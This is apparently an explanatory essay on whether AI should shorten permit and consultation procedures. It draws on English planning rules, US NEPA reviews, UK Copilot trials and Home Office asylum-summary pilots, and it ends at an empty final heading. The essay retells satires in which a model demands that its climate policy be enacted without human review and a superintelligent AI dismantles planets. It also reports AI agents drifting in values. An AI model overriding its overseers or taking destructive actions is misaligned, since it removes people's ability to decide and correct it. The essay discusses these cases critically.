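# AI and Bureaucratic Delay: Consultation, Permits and the Risks of Automated Decisions

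## How permits and consultation work, and where AI can enter

Many building, mining, energy and other projects cannot lawfully go ahead without a permit from a public authority. Before granting one, the authority often holds a stakeholder consultation, in which it asks those affected by the proposal for their views. In many cases the law requires this. Both processes take time. A household in England that wants to build an extension should allow two months or more for an answer, and a US federal agency has two years by law to write the environmental report on a large project such as a mine. Governments in both countries are now building artificial intelligence (AI) tools to shorten the wait.

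What AI tools could change depends on what happens during the wait for a decision. Approval for a house extension in England and a federal environmental review in the United States differ greatly in scale, but every step in either procedure serves at least one of four purposes: gathering facts, hearing those affected, giving reasons or allowing challenge.

### A house extension in England

Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Planning application decision timescales* describes a householder application as a simplified route for people who want to alter or enlarge a single house, but not a flat. The application goes to the local planning authority, usually the district or borough council. Householder applications and similar small cases make up around 70% of a planning officer's workload, according to *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), a blog post from the Ministry of Housing,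 Communities and Local Government (MHCLG).

The council first checks that the application is complete, a step known as validation. The government's planning guidance *Making an application* sets four requirements: a completed form, the correct fee, the documents that national rules demand (including a location plan with the site edged in red and a certificate of who owns the land) and anything else on the council's own published list. Validation gathers the facts in a form that neighbours and officials can check, and the formal process starts only once this is done. Blaby District Council's *How we validate a planning application* sets a target of 10 working days for validation and says consultation opens only afterwards. An applicant who thinks the council is asking for too much can serve a notice disputing the request, but the council then has until the end of the normal decision period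 to reply.

Next the council consults those affected. For a small application it must publish the details on its website, either write to the neighbours or put up a notice at the site, and allow at least 21 days for comments, under the rules in *Consultation and pre-decision matters*. Anyone may comment. Warwick District Council's *How does planning application consultation work?* describes letters to adjoining owners and, where the law requires a site notice, one that the case officer puts up during the site visit. The 21 days run from the date on that notice, so in those cases the comment period cannot start until the officer has visited. For some sites the council must also by law consult bodies such as Historic England or the Environment Agency, known as statutory consultees. They too normally have 21 days, and they must give reasons for their views.

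A veto point is a stage at which one person or body can stop or stall a decision. Neighbours can comment on an application, but their objections do not create a veto point. Most statutory consultees can only recommend refusal. The Mayor of London is an exception, and can direct a council to refuse certain applications of potential strategic importance to the capital. This power will rarely affect small household projects such as kitchen extensions.

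A planning officer then assesses the proposal against the development plan, which contains the council's adopted policies on land use, and against other "material considerations", meaning anything relevant to the use of land in the public interest. *Determining a planning application* does not count a neighbour's worry about the value of their own house, or local opposition unless it rests on valid planning reasons. The officer judges how much weight to give each relevant point, and the courts do not intervene as long as the result is reasonable. The officer may also ask the applicant to change the drawings to meet an objection, and the council then has to consider whether fairness requires a second consultation.

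The council can leave the decision to an officer or reserve it for a committee of elected councillors; the guidance favours leaving cases that raise no significant planning issues to officers. Either way, a refusal must state the full reasons and the policies behind them. The applicant then has 12 weeks to appeal and can use the written reasons to see what to contest. An applicant can also appeal if the council misses the legal deadline, which for a householder application is eight weeks from validation unless the two sides agree a longer period in writing. After 16 weeks without a decision or an agreed extension, the council must refund the fee.

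### Elapsed time and working time

Elapsed time is the calendar time from application to decision. Working time is the hours that officials spend on the case, usually a small part of elapsed time. For example, the council may not lawfully decide a householder application for at least 21 of the 56 days in the eight-week period, however quickly the officer reads the file. The eight weeks exclude the days before validation, which add to the elapsed time.

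Suppose a case needs ten hours of an officer's time. An AI tool that halves the work saves five hours, which is less than one working day out of forty. If nothing else changed, the applicant would hardly notice. But officers handle many cases at once, and an application may spend weeks in a queue, so saving five hours on every file could shorten everyone's wait by weeks. The tool would help much less where applications are waiting for a consultation to close, or for a missing drawing or another body's reply.

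The 21-day consultation rule constrains the ministry's own targets. MHCLG wants to cut processing times for householder applications from eight weeks to four, which would leave about one week outside the consultation period. That is tight but conceivable. Its long-term goal is "near instant processing for routine decisions". If processing includes the consultation, no software can achieve that unless the government shortens or drops the consultation.

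Official decision times can also understate how long applicants wait. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning tells applicants that it is currently agreeing no extensions of time. If a proposal is unacceptable as submitted, the council refuses it and the applicant has to submit a new one. Both decisions may arrive on time even though the applicant has waited through two procedures.

### A federal environmental review in the United States

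The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which dates from 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. Permitting or funding an infrastructure project commonly counts as a major decision. The act does not require an agency to choose the less harmful option. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that the act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

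Few decisions go through the full procedure. The vast majority fall under categorical exclusions, which are agency lists of routine actions that normally have no significant effect. If an agency is unsure whether the effects will be significant, it writes a shorter environmental assessment. Only a proposal with reasonably foreseeable significant effects needs an environmental impact statement, which is the document people usually have in mind when they complain about NEPA.

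A flow chart from the Department of Energy (2015) shows the traditional order of steps. The agency publishes a notice of intent, which begins scoping, the stage when the agency and the public work out which issues and alternatives the study should cover. This lets people raise a problem before analysts have spent a year studying other issues. The agency then drafts the environmental impact statement. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) set out five matters that the statement must address by law: the foreseeable effects, the unavoidable harms, a reasonable range of alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the project would irreversibly commit.

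*National Environmental Policy Act Review Process*, from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes the older practice, under which the public had at least 45 days to comment on a draft statement. The agency preparing the statement considered every substantive comment and did further analysis where necessary. Agencies generally answer such comments before they publish the final statement, but they need not change the text to satisfy anyone. The procedure ends with a record of decision, in which the agency states its choice.

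Opponents can then sue. A court asks whether the agency acted arbitrarily and whether it took what judges call a "hard look" at the consequences; courts have generally not dictated the decision itself. But a court that finds the review inadequate can send the agency back to do more work, so a lawsuit can in effect block a project even though the statute doesn't prohibit it. The Congressional Research Service notes that agencies produce few impact statements, but that opponents challenge a higher share of them in court than of the shorter documents. In May 2025 the Supreme Court limited these challenges. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, it told courts to give agencies "substantial judicial deference" and held that agencies need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place.

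The draft and comment stages have also changed. For nearly five decades, agencies across the government followed rules maintained by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body. The council has now withdrawn those rules, in a rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026). Each agency therefore sets its own procedure, and several, including the Department of the Interior, have made the published draft optional, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Under Interior's final procedures of February 2026, its bureaus must invite comment in the notice of intent but need not ask again or circulate a draft, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026). WilmerHale suggests that companies seeking approval still think strategically about public involvement, because it can reveal objections and help build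 a record that will hold up in court.

The U.S. Code also gives an agency two years to finish an impact statement and limits the text to 150 pages, or 300 for a proposal of extraordinary complexity, not counting appendices. The agency can extend the deadline in consultation with the applicant. If it misses the deadline, the project's sponsor can ask a court to set a new one, normally within 90 days. Under Interior's procedures, a sponsor can also pay a fee for a faster track, which requires the agency to finish the statement within one year of the notice of intent.

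Another provision is relevant to AI, although Congress did not write it with AI in mind. A project sponsor may draft the impact statement itself if the agency supervises the work, evaluates the document independently and takes responsibility for its contents. Officials therefore already routinely sign text that someone else wrote.

### Four degrees of AI involvement

The most limited use of AI in these procedures is for clerical work, where software finds, converts or sorts material and people make the judgments. Extract, a tool that MHCLG developed with the UK government's Incubator for AI, turns old planning documents into usable data, and every council in England now has access to it. Disagreement over this kind of tool is mostly about whether it reads old maps correctly and whether it saves more time than officials spend checking its output.

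Beyond clerical help, AI can make recommendations. In May 2026, MHCLG began testing a planning prototype that analyses incoming applications, finds relevant policies and precedents, flags site constraints and helps the officer reach a decision. The officer still makes the decision, and MHCLG promises that a human planning officer will always be involved in the process. Together, clerical help and recommendation make up decision support, in which AI sorts, summarises, drafts or recommends while an official decides.

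Clerical help is closer to recommendation than it looks. The Department of Energy's *Faster, Better Permitting with PermitAI* (2025) describes a set of tools under development at a US national laboratory. Searching decades of old NEPA documents is plainly clerical. But the plans also include an "initial assessment" of public comments, and an official who reads comments in groups chosen by a machine is already taking some advice from it. The dispute is then less about the tool than about whether the official still judges the case or has fallen into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

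In an automated decision, no official judges the case first. A system might, for example, compare a proposed rear extension with the council's limits on height and depth, then grant or refuse permission by itself. Accuracy still matters, but authority becomes the larger issue. People will want to know who answers for the decision and what counts as a reason for it. A neighbour who objected may also fairly ask whether the objection was heard if no person read it.

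Automated execution means that a machine puts a decision into effect, for example by stopping a payment or issuing a permit. Suppose the same hypothetical system issues the permit as soon as it reaches a result, and the builder starts digging the next morning. An official could instead make the decision and leave only the issuing to the machine. When the machine does both, nobody has a chance to notice an error before it takes effect. The dispute then depends on reversibility, which is how fully, quickly and cheaply people can undo the effects of a decision. A household can appeal against a wrongful refusal or apply again, but nobody can restore a historic building that its owner has pulled down under a wrongly issued permit.

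People disagree about how far along this range governments should go. Some want AI to replace much of the procedure, including a good part of consultation, so that routine cases no longer wait for officials. Others want AI to reduce the work of reading, sorting and drafting while people still make the decisions. Still others think part of the delay is necessary because it gives those affected time to learn of a proposal and object before anyone acts on it.

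## The case for letting AI cut through consultation

People who want AI to replace much of the procedure often express the wish as a joke. In the joke, a capable machine has worked out how to house everyone or cool the planet, but it has to wait for council meetings, permits and another stakeholder workshop. The argument behind the joke has serious defenders, although most of them want something narrower.

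Published satire is less one-sided. Dunn (2023), in *The AI that solved climate change*, imagines a British prime minister who is about to lose office and hopes that a large language model will rescue him. For months the model questions scientists, nurses, financiers and professional gamblers, all sworn to secrecy. At a grand event in Westminster Hall, the prime minister opens a box containing a couple of thousand sheets of policy and says that the country's best brains will now assess it. The machine answers that the policy is finished, that he must carry it out at once, and that it has already considered the economy and the public's right to scrutinise the plan. It gives some examples of the policies, starting with a ban on meat, and the prime minister ends up tearing out the wiring.

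Without the comedy, the argument runs as follows:

1. Delay has large costs.
2. Many procedural steps add little.
3. AI can find a good answer quickly.
4. So AI should act, and the steps should go.

The last line joins two conclusions that need separate support. If delay is costly and many steps add little, governments should drop those steps, with or without AI. Letting AI act requires a further argument, because a machine may find a good answer without having any authority to impose it. Someone can therefore want much less procedure and still want elected politicians and officials to decide, as most of the best-known critics of delay do.

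### Less procedure, with people still deciding

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls the American system a "vetocracy", or rule by veto. In Persuasion's *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done*, he describes how constraints on the state have built up since the 1960s, as corporations, labour unions, homeowners and nonprofits gained the power to stop initiatives they disliked. In Persuasion's *Building Things*, he says the Golden Gate Bridge and the Hoover Dam took a few years to build, while a project of any size now needs years of permitting before work starts.

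His remedy is to remove veto points. A passage quoted in the blog post *How Not to Get Things Done* points out that many interest groups lobby to deregulate the private sector, but few people speak up for deregulating the government itself. He also thinks that leaving things as they are does political harm. He told GZERO Media that part of the impulse towards authoritarian government comes from people who are "just fed up with all the rule-of-law constraints on doing stuff". This was a remark in an interview, and voters also turn to strongmen for other reasons. But if he is even partly right, slow permits do political damage as well as delaying projects.

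Deciding which steps to remove is harder. *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, distinguishes between laws that regulate conduct, such as how much a factory may emit, and vetocracy, the needless delay that arises because so many people can stop beneficial progress at so many points. It says each law regulating conduct should be judged on its own merits. The distinction is useful, but the two sides in a planning dispute disagree about which delays are needless and what progress is beneficial.

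The diagnosis also fits US environmental reviews, which opponents can stall in court, better than applications for house extensions in England. Removing veto points would do little to speed those applications up, because neighbours have no veto and the 21-day comment period would remain.

In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley (2019), a law professor at the University of Michigan, makes the legal case that many procedural steps add little. Administrative lawyers usually defend strict procedure by saying that it makes powerful agencies legitimate and prevents capture, in which factions bend agencies to serve private interests. Bagley accepts that procedure helps with both to some extent, but he thinks it does so less directly than lawyers assume and may worsen the problems it is meant to solve. Extra hearings and comment rounds could make capture worse, for example, because they favour those who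 can pay someone to attend.

In a post for the blog Notice & Comment, Bagley argues that if procedure simply made agencies better, their opponents would have little reason to demand more of it. Yet Republican policymakers have pushed bills such as the Regulatory Accountability Act, knowing that heavy procedural rules will hamstring federal agencies. He addresses the article mainly to his friends on the left, many of whom he fears are helping those who want to "strangle the administrative state". Republican support for such bills is good evidence that procedure slows agencies down. It does not show which steps do more harm than good, and Bagley proposes to undo only the "counterproductive" ones.

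His article found readers well outside law schools. An essay from the Niskanen Center, another think tank, names the journalist Ezra Klein and the government reformer Jennifer Pahlka among the "abundance liberals" who have embraced it. The label comes from *Abundance* (2025), in which Klein and Derek Thompson argue that American liberals must make it easier to build things such as housing and clean energy. Persuasion's *An Abundance Reading List* agrees with the book that permitting reform is necessary, but adds that the state must also build its own capacity. An agency with fewer rules would still be slow if it had too few competent staff.

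Infrastructure also needs funding, which faster permits would not provide. The American Interest's *Too Much Law and Too Little Infrastructure* (2016) blames both main American parties for the state of the country's infrastructure. It argues that Democrats are comfortable "permitting new projects to death", while Republicans have, since the early 1990s, blocked increases in the petrol tax that pays for highways.

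### What faster thinking would add

None of these writers needs AI to make the argument, and Klein doubts that it would help much. The blog post *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy* quotes a passage in which he describes Washington as full of proposals to decarbonise the economy, reward drug development with prizes and solve the housing crisis. "They just don't pass," he writes, because American institutions have become "biased against action rather than toward it". If he is right, the country already has plenty of proposals, and using AI to produce more would not remove the main obstacle to passing them.

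Fukuyama has reportedly applied the same reasoning to AI. According to Orange Pill Wiki's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, a summary of his 2025 essay of that name, he argues that a lack of intelligence is not what limits economic growth today. Growth, in this account, depends on building physical objects, working through institutions, and repeated exchanges between policymakers and citizens while a policy takes effect. Fukuyama, the leading critic of vetocracy, would therefore be an awkward ally for anyone who wants to replace those exchanges with a model's output.

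Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is far more hopeful about what AI can do, but he too treats human institutions as a limit. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggests that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, but lists obstacles including slow experiments, missing data, laws and people's habits. He does not propose that AI should override the laws, and his example of clinical trials suggests another way to save time. Much of their slowness, he writes, comes from the need to test drugs that barely work, so a drug with a large and obvious effect could get through sooner. Similarly, a permit proposal that AI has helped to improve may raise fewer objections and pass the same review faster.

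Hudson Institute's *Why We Can't Have Nice Things* more clearly expresses the view that machines should do the work of deciding. It calls bureaucracy "an early and primitive form of computational system", which applies something like algorithms to each request. On this view, an official with a rulebook is a slow processor, and the information revolution should have sped up permits long ago. The comparison works well when the official only has to check whether a complete application meets a height limit, but badly where the law, like English planning law, tells the official to weigh considerations against each other without fixing the weights. Somebody has to choose those weights before a computer can apply them.

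Several governments have started to use AI to write and revise the rules themselves. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan for AI to help draft new laws and amend old ones, which its government expected to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. Ohio has used an AI tool to search its administrative code for outdated and duplicated rules. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, then the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had built a tool to help eliminate about half of all federal regulations. These plans go further than giving a planning officer an AI assistant, but people still have to enact or repeal the text. Repealing a US federal regulation generally requires its own public comment period. The UAE's Federal National Council can advise on bills but cannot block them, so faster drafting should save a larger share of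 the total time there.

Even satirists find it hard to give a machine authority of its own. Negrin and VanderMey (2017), in *Satire*, propose America's first AI member of Congress, but they want voters to elect it. In Public Finance's *Do computers dream of running a local authority?*, two plotters install an AI as a council's chief executive and tell everyone that he is a man who works remotely and avoids video calls because he was disfigured in an accident. The plotters assume that people will take orders from a chief executive they have never seen, as long as they believe he is a person.

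### Does everyone want the same thing?

Dunn's story shows how quickly agreement on a machine's goal can disappear, though the common joke takes that agreement for granted. Everyone in Westminster Hall wants an end to the heat. Then the machine lists what this requires: no meat, no sports utility vehicles, no golf, and energy companies that must switch entirely to renewable power within five years or face nationalisation. The plan may well be the best way to stabilise the climate, but it also decides who must make sacrifices, and the audience had never agreed on that.

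Supporters of faster decisions reasonably reply that a society can settle its goals once, through elections and legislation, and then apply them without reopening the argument at every site. English councils already adopt development plans, and a householder whose extension complies with the plan might fairly ask why the neighbours should have another say. This argument is strongest when the plan is precise. If a plan's goals include both building more homes and protecting local character, the person or machine applying it to a particular street still has to resolve the conflict between them.

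### Do the people consulted know anything useful?

A real planning model would have less information about a particular street than its residents do, at least until someone wrote down what they know. Asking the public would be a waste of time if the model already had every relevant fact, but even the machine in Dunn's story has to interview people for months, and it keeps asking for new people to interview.

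Bella Caledonia's *The AI Backlash Is Real. And It's Winning* (2026) reports that the City of Edinburgh Council unanimously refused permission for a 213-megawatt data centre at a former Royal Bank of Scotland site in South Gyle, although planning officers had recommended approval. The magazine, which sides with the objectors, credits the refusal to residents and activists who brought studies of water use and local damage. The article does not show that the officers were unaware of those studies or that the studies changed any votes, but it does count against the assumption that people who object to a project have not read about it.

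A supporter of AI could answer that a model can quickly find published studies of water use, so the officers could have had them on the first day. That is a fair point about documents, but some knowledge exists only in people's heads. To gather it, the supporter could propose asking early and widely, perhaps with software that interviews hundreds of residents in a week. This would be a real improvement on a notice tied to a lamp post, but the supporter would then be arguing for faster consultation rather than for abolishing it.

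### Is objection a mistake or a conflict of interest?

Better information can change the minds of people who object by mistake, but it does little to persuade those who understand a project and stand to lose from it. In Edinburgh, officers and councillors considered the same data centre proposal and reached opposite conclusions. Even if they had agreed on every fact about water, they could still have disagreed about whether the project's benefits justified the local damage.

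Some critics of consultation joke about objectors' self-interest. Brasuell (2019), in *Friday Funny*, describes a piece by Chas Gillespie for the humour site McSweeney's, written as a speech for "every NIMBY" ("not in my backyard") at a public hearing. The speaker begins by greeting friends and neighbours and telling them "I know you, you know me". The people who would live in the new homes are not neighbours yet, and nobody in the room knows them. If objectors are defending an interest, supporters of speed can argue that a hearing lets them voice it while excluding people with the opposing interest. The section after next considers how far this matches the people who really attend.

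Vetoes are also useful when the powerful party's goals conflict with everyone else's. In *Survival without dignity*, a comic story on the forum LessWrong, red tape saves the world from a superintelligent AI. The AI begins to take the planets apart for material, which would freeze Earth, but it was made by Californian companies and obeys Californian law. Settlers on Mars claim the right to consultation as an indigenous tribe. Elsewhere in the solar system, residents of billionaires' holiday homes can challenge any development that spoils the view, including the dismantling of the planet.

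Earlier in the same story, red tape had done harm. Companies could not get permits to power large computing clusters in America, so they built them in the Gulf, where a foreign intelligence service gained secret access. The rules obstruct good and bad projects alike, and the story ends well only by luck. It isn't evidence of how often a veto prevents a disaster, but it shows why we need to count the bad projects that rules stop as well as the good ones they delay.

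### Waiting as a decision with victims

Supporters of speed answer all three objections by arguing that waiting is also a choice and has consequences for people. A family goes another year without a home, or a coal plant runs for another year because a wind farm has no permit. People harmed by a project's absence may never learn which hearing was responsible, whereas those harmed by a project can often object or sue.

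This means that a procedural step needs a justification, like any other public expense. A simple calculation shows what the justification would have to look like. Let *m* be the months that a step adds, *C* the cost of each month's delay, *H* the harm from a serious mistake, and *d* the amount by which the step lowers the probability of that mistake. Judged purely as a way to catch mistakes, the step is worth keeping if

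*d* × *H* > *m* × *C*.

Suppose a consultation delays a scheme by two months and each month of delay costs £100,000, for a total of £200,000. A serious mistake would cost £5 million. If the consultation lowers the chance of that mistake from 6% to 1%, it saves £250,000 on average and is worth the wait. Now suppose an AI check on the first day has already cut the risk to 2%. Lowering it to 1% through consultation saves only £50,000 on average, which is less than the £200,000 cost of the delay.

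This is probably the best form of the case for AI, because it explains how a new tool could make a once sensible step unnecessary. It depends on the AI check catching the same mistakes as the consultation would. If they catch different ones, the consultation keeps most of its value. The calculation also adds everyone's gains and losses together, so a scheme can pass easily even if one street bears nearly all of the harm. It also gives no value to the hearing itself, which people may want even when nothing they say changes the result.

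Impatience can also mislead people about which steps are empty. In *Area Man Angry AI Not Silver Bullet*, a satire on the website of the essayist Gwern, a logistics analyst is stuck in traffic beside a half-built car wash. He sees an expensive machine standing idle and, without asking why, concludes that robots should have finished the job overnight, though his only experience of robotics is programming a vacuum cleaner. At the next red light he complains that adaptive signals could cut delays by 20%, which the story presents as somewhat prophetic. The traffic light is the better target for automation because it follows a fixed timer and a bad setting can be corrected within minutes.

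## The case for AI as a help to officials and citizens, with people deciding

Many people who want faster decisions would still leave each one to an official and use AI only for the work around it. Their argument starts from cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands.

To decide a case, an official has to find the relevant rules and earlier decisions, read what the applicant and others have sent in, compare the documents, and write up the result. They also have to make judgements, such as whether an account is believable or whether a neighbour's loss of light outweighs a family's need for space. If software does most of the searching, reading, comparing and drafting, the official should have more attention left for these judgements.

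Officials who decide asylum claims, for example, can have a lot to read. Interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Officials also have to search government notes on conditions in the claimant's country, and if they return to a case after a break, they may have to reread much of it.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) takes the theory behind this argument from Herbert Simon, who held that administrators make decisions under "bounded rationality". They lack the time, information and mental capacity to examine every option, so they settle for one that is good enough. If AI reduced their reading, they might consider a few more options.

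The argument can fail if checking the software's work takes as much effort as doing the work unaided. It can also fail if a manager with a backlog uses the saved time to give each official more cases. Applicants would welcome the shorter queue, but officials would have no more attention for each judgement than before.

### What dealing with government costs a citizen

Applicants also face administrative burden. A 2015 article by Donald Moynihan, Pamela Herd and Hope Harvey, which Caputo cites, divides this burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Supporters of AI can point to a task in each category that software could take over.

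Learning costs come from finding out what the rules are and whether they apply. Caputo proposes that agencies publish a chatbot alongside each proposed rule. It would explain the proposal in plain language, answer questions about a reader's own circumstances and cite the official document behind each answer. Its answers would have no legal force. People also have to learn that a decision is coming. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay in the newsletter Free Systems, suggests that personal AI "delegates" could monitor council meetings and flag decisions that affect their users. The suggestion concerns American city councils, but such a delegate could also help an English resident who never walks past the site notice.

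Compliance costs are the forms, evidence and deadlines that government agencies require. AI delegates could submit this paperwork for people, or claim benefits they qualify for but have never got around to requesting.

Psychological costs include the stress of dealing with an office whose reasons make no sense. Caputo describes the typical letter refusing a benefit as boilerplate that cites obscure criteria. An AI system with access to the file could instead explain, for example, that the medical evidence did not show the claimant was unable to do desk work, and describe what evidence an appeal would need. Caputo expects people to accept bad news more readily when they understand the reasons. He adds that the letter must give the real reasons, because an agency could also use fluent explanations to discourage appeals.

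An AI system's weaknesses matter more when it acts for someone than when it only explains things. In Free Systems' own experiments, AI agents that did repetitive, grinding work began to express different political values. In another test, small changes to the wording of shareholder proposals reversed an AI system's voting recommendations. The company that built the model also keeps control of it, which could be awkward for a citizen who wants to use it to file a complaint about that company. The essay treats these as design problems, but concedes that many political problems come from conflicts of values "that no amount of intelligence can undo".

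### Making decisions readable, so that some procedure can go

Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, also has an explanation for why procedure piled up. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways, because judges and legislators could not work out what a reasonable freight rate was. The courts were supposed to keep the commission within the law, but they could not follow its economics. By 1913 the Supreme Court had settled on checking the commission's record to see whether it had heard enough evidence and treated the parties properly, while leaving its conclusions alone.

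On this account, overseers police procedure because the substance now takes too much effort to understand. Caputo finds the same pattern in the New Deal of the 1930s and in the environmental regulation of the 1970s and 1980s. He calls the resulting bargains between agencies and their overseers "settlements", and each one added requirements but seldom removed old ones. His example is a recent change to the US air quality standard for fine particles. Changing that one number took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble.

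AI could support a fourth settlement by making the substance of agency decisions easier to understand. A congressional aide could ask an AI which assumptions a cost estimate depends on, and learn that the benefits exceed the costs only if the agency values future harms in a certain way. Judges and members of the public could question the same record. Once overseers can test an agency's reasoning directly, they have less need for procedural steps as a substitute.

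Caputo wants a working substitute in place before undoing counterproductive steps, whereas Bagley, in his case against procedure, would undo them now. Caputo's substitute would also create paperwork, because agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system they rely on, recording its purpose, test results and later changes. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. Caputo expects this to cost less overall because one audit can cover thousands of decisions. He accepts that if audit costs rise in proportion to the systems' complexity, the dossier will be one more layer of procedure and his proposal will have failed.

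Caputo also thinks some procedure should remain even if the technology works, because it lets people take part and helps make decisions legitimate. The larger reductions in procedure depend on techniques for verifying what an AI system is pursuing, which he describes as being at an early stage. A more immediate problem is that an agency that builds a chatbot to explain its own proposal has an obvious incentive to stress the benefits, so he wants independent reviewers to sample the answers.

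He thinks AI's role should depend on the kind of decision. He is most hopeful about high-volume cases decided on fairly fixed criteria, in which he includes permit approvals. For technical rules, such as air quality standards, AI can make expert judgement easier to audit without replacing it. Where the choice is mainly about values, AI should only lay out the trade-offs, because a system that appears to resolve them presents a political choice as a technical one.

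English planning cases do not fit neatly into this scheme, because a single case can require both fixed checks and value judgements. An officer would have to notice when the work moves from one to the other.

### What staff report and what evaluators timed

The UK government has tested part of the cognitive load argument on its own staff. In its largest trial, 20,000 employees used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, for the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

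That figure is based on users' own estimates of the time they saved. In a survey with 7,115 responses, users chose from ranges, and analysts took the midpoint of each, counting the top range as 60 minutes. About 17% had noticed no clear saving. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports a similar average of 19 minutes a day from a six-month trial with 3,549 staff at the Department for Work and Pensions. That trial covered central office staff but not frontline workers such as those in Jobcentres, so its average may not apply to people who handle claims.

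The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is more useful because its analysts compared reported savings with timed work. They collected diaries from 300 staff, who recorded how long each task took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The analysts then corrected these estimates by counting the time spent as a loss if people had thrown the output away or had done the task only because they had Copilot. This cut the average saving per task from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis, and from 1.5 hours to 1.3 for drafting documents.

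Evaluators watched six Copilot users and five non-users carry out set tasks. A second analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot (min:sec) | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 07:30 | 07:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
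| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Summarising produced the best result by a wide margin. On data analysis, the Copilot users were slower and less accurate, although staff had reported large time savings in their diaries. Each average comes from a handful of people who may have differed in skill, and the department treats these results as supplementary. Still, the data analysis result is a good reason not to treat self-reported time savings as measured ones.

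The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on this. Some staff said they had used the time for more strategic work, while others had attended training or taken a walk at lunchtime. All of these uses may be good for staff, but only the strategic work resembles the freed attention that supporters of AI promise.

In both evaluations, the tool was weaker on work that required more judgement. Policy teams in the cross-government trial found that it struggled when sources contained several contrasting opinions, as most consultation files do. At the Department for Business and Trade, legal and policy staff found it less suitable than colleagues in human resources or communications did. One of them said with legal text "it's important that every word is right".

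### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office trials of 2024 come closer to the work of deciding a case. Officials tried one tool that summarised interview transcripts and another that searched for country policy information and summarised what it found. The stated aim of the first was to reduce cognitive load and help officials get to know or remember a case more quickly.

The summary tool was tested in two eight-week phases. Sixty decision-makers used it in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without it in each. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies roughly 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. For the search tool, 50 users and 30 non-users logged 484 cases. The users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, 25 of them while writing the decision.

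The comparison groups make these figures stronger than those from the Copilot survey, because nobody had to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. But the decision-makers logged their own times, and the groups may have differed in other ways because the Home Office picked the units that were available to take part.

Technical specialists checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information. Ordinary use might not include this check, in which case officials would see the faulty summaries too. The 23 minutes also leaves out the specialists' work, because it counts only the decision-makers' time on transcripts.

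Reviewers later examined a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion held up with and without the tools. This is mildly reassuring, but the evaluation does not report the sample size, and the summary pilot was too small to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups of claimants.

In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) describes the summary tool as an aid that officials cannot use to decide a claim. The Home Office said in another written answer, also titled *Asylum*, that it had not yet rolled the tool out operationally.

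### Is reading the file part of judging it?

The main objection to such tools is that officials come to understand a case by reading it, so relying on a summary can leave them with a poorer understanding. The campaign group Open Rights Group argues that summarising an asylum case always means omitting, simplifying and selecting, and that this may affect outcomes in ways nobody can see or predict. The Home Office has refused a freedom of information request for the prompts, which are the model's instructions for summarising.

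Suppose a claimant gives one date for an arrest on page 8 of a 50-page transcript, another on page 41, and an explanation for the confusion on page 43. A summary might include only the first date. Every word of it would be true, but an official who started from it would see neither the discrepancy nor the explanation, and so would lose the chance to decide whether the dates matter.

Supporters can reply that officials also read imperfectly, because they get tired and forget what they read last month. In the Department for Business and Trade's timed tests, people who summarised reports unaided scored 2.5 for accuracy, while those using Copilot scored 4. This is the best evidence for their argument, though the analyst marked the written summaries and did not test what the writers had understood.

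They can also point to how decision-makers used the asylum summaries. Several described them as a refresher, and a reminder does little harm to an official who already knows the case. The risk is greater when an official reads the summary first and never reads the transcript.

Page references would help as well. The designers left them out to keep the pilot simple, and some users said this was why they saved little time. With a reference beside each statement, an official could check a doubtful one in seconds. But references don't show what a summary has left out. To find that, the official has to read the transcript and loses the 23 minutes. Caputo hopes oversight will take little effort, partly because checking work usually takes less effort than producing it, but finding omissions is an exception.

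The reply is therefore stronger for search than for summaries. The Home Office's search tool finds policy notes for officials, who must still open the full note and read the text that matters before relying on it. The tool can miss a relevant note, but so can a person searching by hand.

Some participants in the cross-government trial worried about becoming dependent on AI for work that involves critical thinking, a slower harm that would not show up in any single case. None of the three evaluations published in 2025 tested this by comparing how well staff reasoned unaided before and after using the tools. The Home Office interviewed 11 users of the summaries, and none felt that the tool had influenced their decisions, but people subject to automation bias would probably say the same.

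The Home Office says that new officials find searching for country information especially time-consuming, so a search tool could save them the most time. But they may also learn the most from doing the search themselves. The department could test whether the tools reduce that learning by asking officials trained with and without them to decide the same set of files unaided after a year.

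## The case for keeping consultation and delay

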